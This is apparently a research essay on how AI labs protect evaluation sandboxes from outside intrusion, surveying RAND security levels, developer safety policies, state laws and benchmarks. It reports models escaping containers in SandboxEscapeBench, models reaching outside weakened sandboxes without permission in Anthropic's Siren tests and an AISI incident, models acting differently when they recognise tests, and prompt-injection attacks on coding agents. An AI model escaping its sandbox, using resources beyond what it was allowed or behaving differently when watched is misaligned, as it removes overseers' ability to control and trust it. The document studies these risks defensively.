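| OpenAI's redesign | Partly in place in August 2026 | The main purpose | Partial: account monitoring and locked networks help most | Tighter access announced without details |
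| Confidential VM | On sale from major cloud companies | No better than an ordinary VM, and harder to watch | Keeps out the host's software and administrators, but not flaws in the software inside or physical attacks | Protects weights that run inside it, but not careless backups |
| Airlock | Prototype on emulated hardware | Limits the agent to approved connections, even after it takes over its VM | Keeps out a hostile host, but not someone using the owner's account | None, because the weights are elsewhere |
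| Double-blind evaluation | Pilot with two evaluators | Not tested, because the model ran no commands | Keeps each side's secrets from the other, with some trust in Google | Removes the need to give testers a copy, but leaves the developer's copies as they were |

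## Do security standards and tests cover intrusion from outside?

Outsiders can rarely inspect how a laboratory has built its containment, so they have to judge it by the standards the laboratory says it meets and the test results it publishes. Most standards for AI models focus on protecting the weights, and most published tests begin with the model already inside the sandbox, so neither provides much evidence about whether someone could break into a test environment.

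### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined one security level (SL) for each of its five classes of attacker. It put each protective measure in the level of the weakest class that could plausibly carry out the attack the measure protects against (a feasibility score above 1 out of 5). It then adjusted the lists with experts, partly to add spare layers of defence in case one failed. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

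| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing it adds | What it asks of suppliers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers attacking at random | Internal reviews | A check of a program's reputation before use | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Mandatory outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws | A review of each supplier's security | Not specified |
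| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration tests, attacks by an elite outside team | Security that matches the laboratory's own | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Manual and automated attempts to copy the weights out | SLSA Level 3 for all software | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | An active search for unknown flaws | Only in-house or extremely reliable sources | 8 |

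A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system. At SL3, the outside team gets a large budget, sees the design and the code, and tries attacks that an insider could carry out. This is close to the test needed for intrusion into a sandbox from outside, although the team's target is the model's weights.

SL2 does not cover insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still have no defence against a contractor who shares a login, which is reportedly how unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview.

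Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. Some believed SL3's measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, and said that standard products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. It also described its lists of measures as information for security teams, not a compliance regime, so a company that says it meets a level is usually reporting its own judgement.

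RAND considered five settings where a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public use through an interface, and use on another organisation's machines. Dangerous-capability evaluation is not one of them. An evaluation may overlap with research or internal use, but that doesn't establish who must protect an outside tester's sandbox, the test questions or the results.

In the imaginary evaluation, a laboratory at SL3 would guard the weights server well. Few people could access the weights, and they would do so through software that makes copying hard. The contractor's account would get less attention because it can only send requests and read results. Some SL3 measures would still hinder a thief. RAND recommends limiting how many requests one login can make and monitoring for malicious requests, mainly so that nobody can reconstruct the model from its answers. But a thief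 who wants one working cyberattack needs far fewer requests than a thief who wants to imitate the whole model.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in force since July 2026 has four thresholds.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
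|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Stand in for scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Commit serious sabotage, if trusted with sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Restrict and monitor AI systems inside the company |
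| Automate research in key fields, beginning with AI | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

The recommendations come closest to covering intrusion from outside. They ask developers to show that attackers could not cause catastrophe through "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which covers the use of a stolen login and tampering with a model as well as the theft of its weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

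Anthropic's 2026 plan builds on ASL-3, an earlier package of protections that does not cover some insiders. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The 2026 plan commits Anthropic to looking for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI, once models can automate research, but not to withstanding attacks by them.

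None of the four thresholds is defined by a model's skill at cyberattacks either, although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market because of that skill. The company might protect such a model as strictly as any other, but the table contains no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

The consequences of missing a target have also changed. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required protections before a model reached the next level. The new one relies more on published goals, regular risk reports and outside review. That may be a more honest account of what a single company can guarantee, but a security failure now has fewer automatic consequences.

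The policy treats suppliers mostly as sources of software. Its first recommendation mentions central control of third-party applications and updates, and the officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts. Neither provision clearly covers a testing firm's own machines, although Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that one partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents Anthropic disclosed. So far, better rules for test environments have come from individual testers after something went wrong. AISI used to leave internet access on by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI stopped doing this after Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

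Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its thresholds more directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version calls for security in line with SL2 for models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. This approach is easier to check than Anthropic's, but SL2, the level it sets for models with dangerous cyber skills, leaves out insiders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't use RAND levels and instead lists kinds of controls, including access management, supply-chain security and independent audits.

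### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The clause therefore covers insiders as well as outsiders, but it does not cover test results, tool sandboxes or use of a model without access to its weights. The law also lets each developer decide how strong the protection must be.

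Its list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state, includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if death or bodily injury results. A spy could copy a dangerous model and keep the copy secret for years without triggering that clause. The clause also would not cover the forum members who used Mythos Preview, because they never had the weights and nobody reported an injury.

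New York's legislature passed a broader list of reportable incidents in its RAISE Act in June 2025. The list included unauthorised access to a model's weights and unauthorised use of a model, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Mythos case might have qualified. The governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so the original wording shows what legislators considered but is not a guide to what developers must now do.

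Illinois adds independent audits of large developers. How much these help against intrusion depends on what the auditor does, and one who compares a company's conduct with its own framework may never try to log in with a stolen password. The roughly yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy has the same limit, since it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

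The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to stating a threat model. Signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others they expect. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within days, even if no one is injured. Of these rules, the code is the most likely to require a report of a break-in to a test environment, but signing it is voluntary.

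### SandboxEscapeBench

Tests of escape from inside are much more concrete. AISI and the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026, in the paper *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. It has 18 tasks, each a container in which the researchers planted a known weakness. Four weaknesses are in the software that coordinates containers, eight in the settings or programs that run them, and six in the kernel.

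The container runs inside a VM that holds a file with a secret text. A model that retrieves the text has escaped from the container. The model is told that its task is to escape but not which weakness is present. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two other experts' ratings agreed well with the first expert's.

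Each model made five attempts at each task. The large models escaped most of the time on tasks at levels 1 and 2, which a professional could solve in under half an hour. These tasks involve the kind of mistakes people make when they set up a test in a hurry. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

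A result of zero successes in five attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the model's true chance of success on a task is *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A model that escapes 45% of the time would fail all five attempts in about one test in 20. Pooling several tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on their average escape rate, so one easy task among hard ones could go unnoticed. A model working inside a real sandbox may get thousands of attempts.

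The zero scores stood for about two months, until the researchers tested Mythos Preview with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million and it solved every task at least once. It failed 14 attempts, which would be about 16% if it made all 90, and in each the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's own actions. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and cut the model off.

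The benchmark deliberately leaves out most of what an outsider has to do. It assumes that the attacker can already run code in the container, and it excludes escapes from the hypervisor, attacks through the processor and attempts to persuade staff. Nobody monitors the sandbox during an attempt. During development, models found four routes out that the researchers had not intended, and two of them used default login details that the researchers had overlooked in the VM layer. This is relevant to intrusion because leftover credentials are among the first things a human intruder looks for.

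Andronchik and Lokhmakov, whose comparison of sandbox products also leaves out attacks on the management layer, took their threat model from AISI.

### Whether a model will leave

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can escape when told to, while Anthropic's newer test, Siren, measures whether it will when nobody has asked. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment.

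*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a stronger outer sandbox. Each scenario is an ordinary maintenance job. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the flawed sandbox or permit it to use anything outside it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources without reasonable justification |
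|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6 to 1.6% |

The newest models still reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, so their behavior after a way out had opened improved most. Anthropic is not sure why. Describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's standing instructions, and telling it to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96%. Anthropic cautions that the percentages apply to these tempting scenarios, not to ordinary use.

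The same tendency shows in the November 2026 announcement of Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model is better at finding software flaws and less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. The first change raises the risk of escape and the second lowers it. For a developer worried about intruders, only the first change matters much, and it makes the model more worth stealing.

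A model's low tendency to escape offers little protection once an intruder is giving it instructions. A thief with a working login could order the model to leave and rewrite its standing instructions to remove the text that made it behave. Siren, which has the model choose between an honest task and a temptation, does not test that situation. Anthropic's main cyber tests for Mythos 5.1, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, don't test it either. Anthropic reports them as measures of the model's own ability to attack.

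Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising tests. The system card, the safety document published with Mythos 5.2, describes behavioural audits in which an automated investigator examined the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the 43% figure and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes behaviour. Those audits are separate from the sandbox tests, so the figure is a reason for caution about the escape results but does not refute them.

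### What researchers study

The academic literature has a similar slant. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. Six papers concern escape and adversarial benchmarks, six concern permissions for agents, and five concern isolation. None of the categories covers an outsider who breaks into the host or takes over the management layer.

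This is partly because Rashidi looked only for work on the boundary between an agent and the machine it uses, which excluded the large body of research on ordinary break-ins to cloud systems. The survey therefore shows only that researchers on agent security treat intrusion as a subject for other fields, not that nobody studies it.

Some categories do involve outsiders, because they cover ways for a stranger's material to reach an agent. Four papers study the protocol through which agents connect to outside tools, two study how agents handle credentials, and one studies the packaging of add-ons. The survey also records two flaws, since fixed, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious project folder could have exploited them before the user had agreed to trust it, and one could have leaked the user's Anthropic API key.

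Rashidi concludes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes that whoever wrote the policy is honest. Rashidi is mainly concerned about mistakes in writing the policy, but an intruder who can edit it through a stolen administrator's account breaks the same assumption, and the mechanism would then enforce the intruder's rules. Airlock has this weakness too.

The survey also found that no paper on isolation had yet tested its own defence by attacking it, as one project had done with lists of forbidden commands. That project collected 1,709 such lists from public code and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

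### What an inbound test would look like

An intrusion test modeled on SandboxEscapeBench would start outside the sandbox, with different exercises for different routes in. Testers would receive what a particular attacker has, such as a contractor's login, control of a package the laboratory installs or an ordinary internet connection. They would then try to reach something of value, and the score would record what they reached, how long it took and whether anybody noticed.

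| Starting point | Exercise | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Penetration test | Cathedral's agents reached some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 |
| Material that an agent reads | Contest for attacks on coding agents | Results for three products at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 |
| A neighbour's VM | Contest for hypervisor escapes | The attack on ESXi at the same event |
| A contractor's or employee's account | Insider exercise | Plans, but no known results |
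| A package or supplier | Supply-chain exercise and supplier audit | Plans, but no known results |
| Access to the weights server | Attempts to copy the weights out | No known results |

The closest public test of intrusion from outside is a Zero Day Initiative contest, which Rashidi says added Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor as targets in 2026. An entry had to begin with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and cross a security boundary while the agent was doing a common task. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text did not count. Contestants demonstrated real flaws in all three products, though the vendors already knew about several of those used against Claude Code and Codex. The contest is good evidence that outsiders can get in through an agent on somebody's computer, but it did not test any laboratory's evaluation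 system, which may have stronger barriers around the agent.

Anthropic has described exercises that would fill other rows. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, included having outside penetration testers simulate insider threats and compromised software suppliers, and using *honeypots*, decoys such as fake model weights. Companies may run many such exercises without saying so, and an outsider cannot tell a laboratory that runs them well from one that does not run them.

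The term "red-teaming" can mislead here. It means testing by people who act as attackers, but the "world-class internal red-teaming" goal that Anthropic completed in October 2026 concerned attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Previous goals* (2026). A product can resist those attempts while an intruder gets in through a supplier's account.

A few failed break-ins would be weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. By the calculation used above, the true success rate could still be as high as 95% after one failed attempt. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 independent failures, and no laboratory pays for 59 full penetration tests. Testers also learn as they go, so their attempts are not independent. A statement that testers failed to get in is worth little unless it also gives their skill, their time and the access they started with. The flaws they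 find are better evidence, because each one certainly existed.

### Why companies keep the results private

A full penetration test report would help an attacker break in, because it lists weaknesses, some of which may take months to repair, and shows which alarms failed to sound. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), its public list of safety goals, omits some passages to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. Decoys lose most of their value once people know where they are. Reports on suppliers also contain other companies' secrets, which a laboratory may have promised to protect.

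Publishing a security score could do harm even without any details. A company that announced it was below SL3 would be telling criminal groups that they had a fair chance of breaking in. The companies that test themselves most thoroughly would also find the most flaws and look the least safe, which could discourage testing.

These arguments are convincing for the details of an unrepaired weakness, but much less so for other information about the tests, which would be of little use to an attacker. Vendors such as Broadcom and AWS routinely publish the kind, severity and repair date of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it, and a laboratory could do the same for the flaws its testers found. It could also say when it last ran an insider exercise, whether the exercise covered test environments and suppliers, what access the testers started with, and how soon somebody noticed them.

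Confidential review is another option. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers who see its risk reports with only the redactions the law requires, and it says the company would not withhold material from them merely because it was sensitive. Since at least 200 employees also receive the unredacted reports, a qualified auditor can see them too. Anthropic must currently arrange a full outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed a lot from the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that approves the choice of reviewers, can also require a public or private review of all or part of a report. The policy requires reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities but does not mention expertise in computer security.

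SandboxEscapeBench shows that partial publication works. The researchers released the 18 tasks and the success rates but kept a separate set of tasks private, so that they can still measure models that may have seen the public ones. They published detailed failures of other organisations' models, whereas a laboratory that reported on intrusion would be publishing its own failures. Embarrassment is probably part of the reason so few do, though companies seldom say so. A customer, regulator or partner deciding how far to trust a laboratory can look up how often Mythos 5 misused a way out of its sandbox, but not how often anyone has tried to break in.
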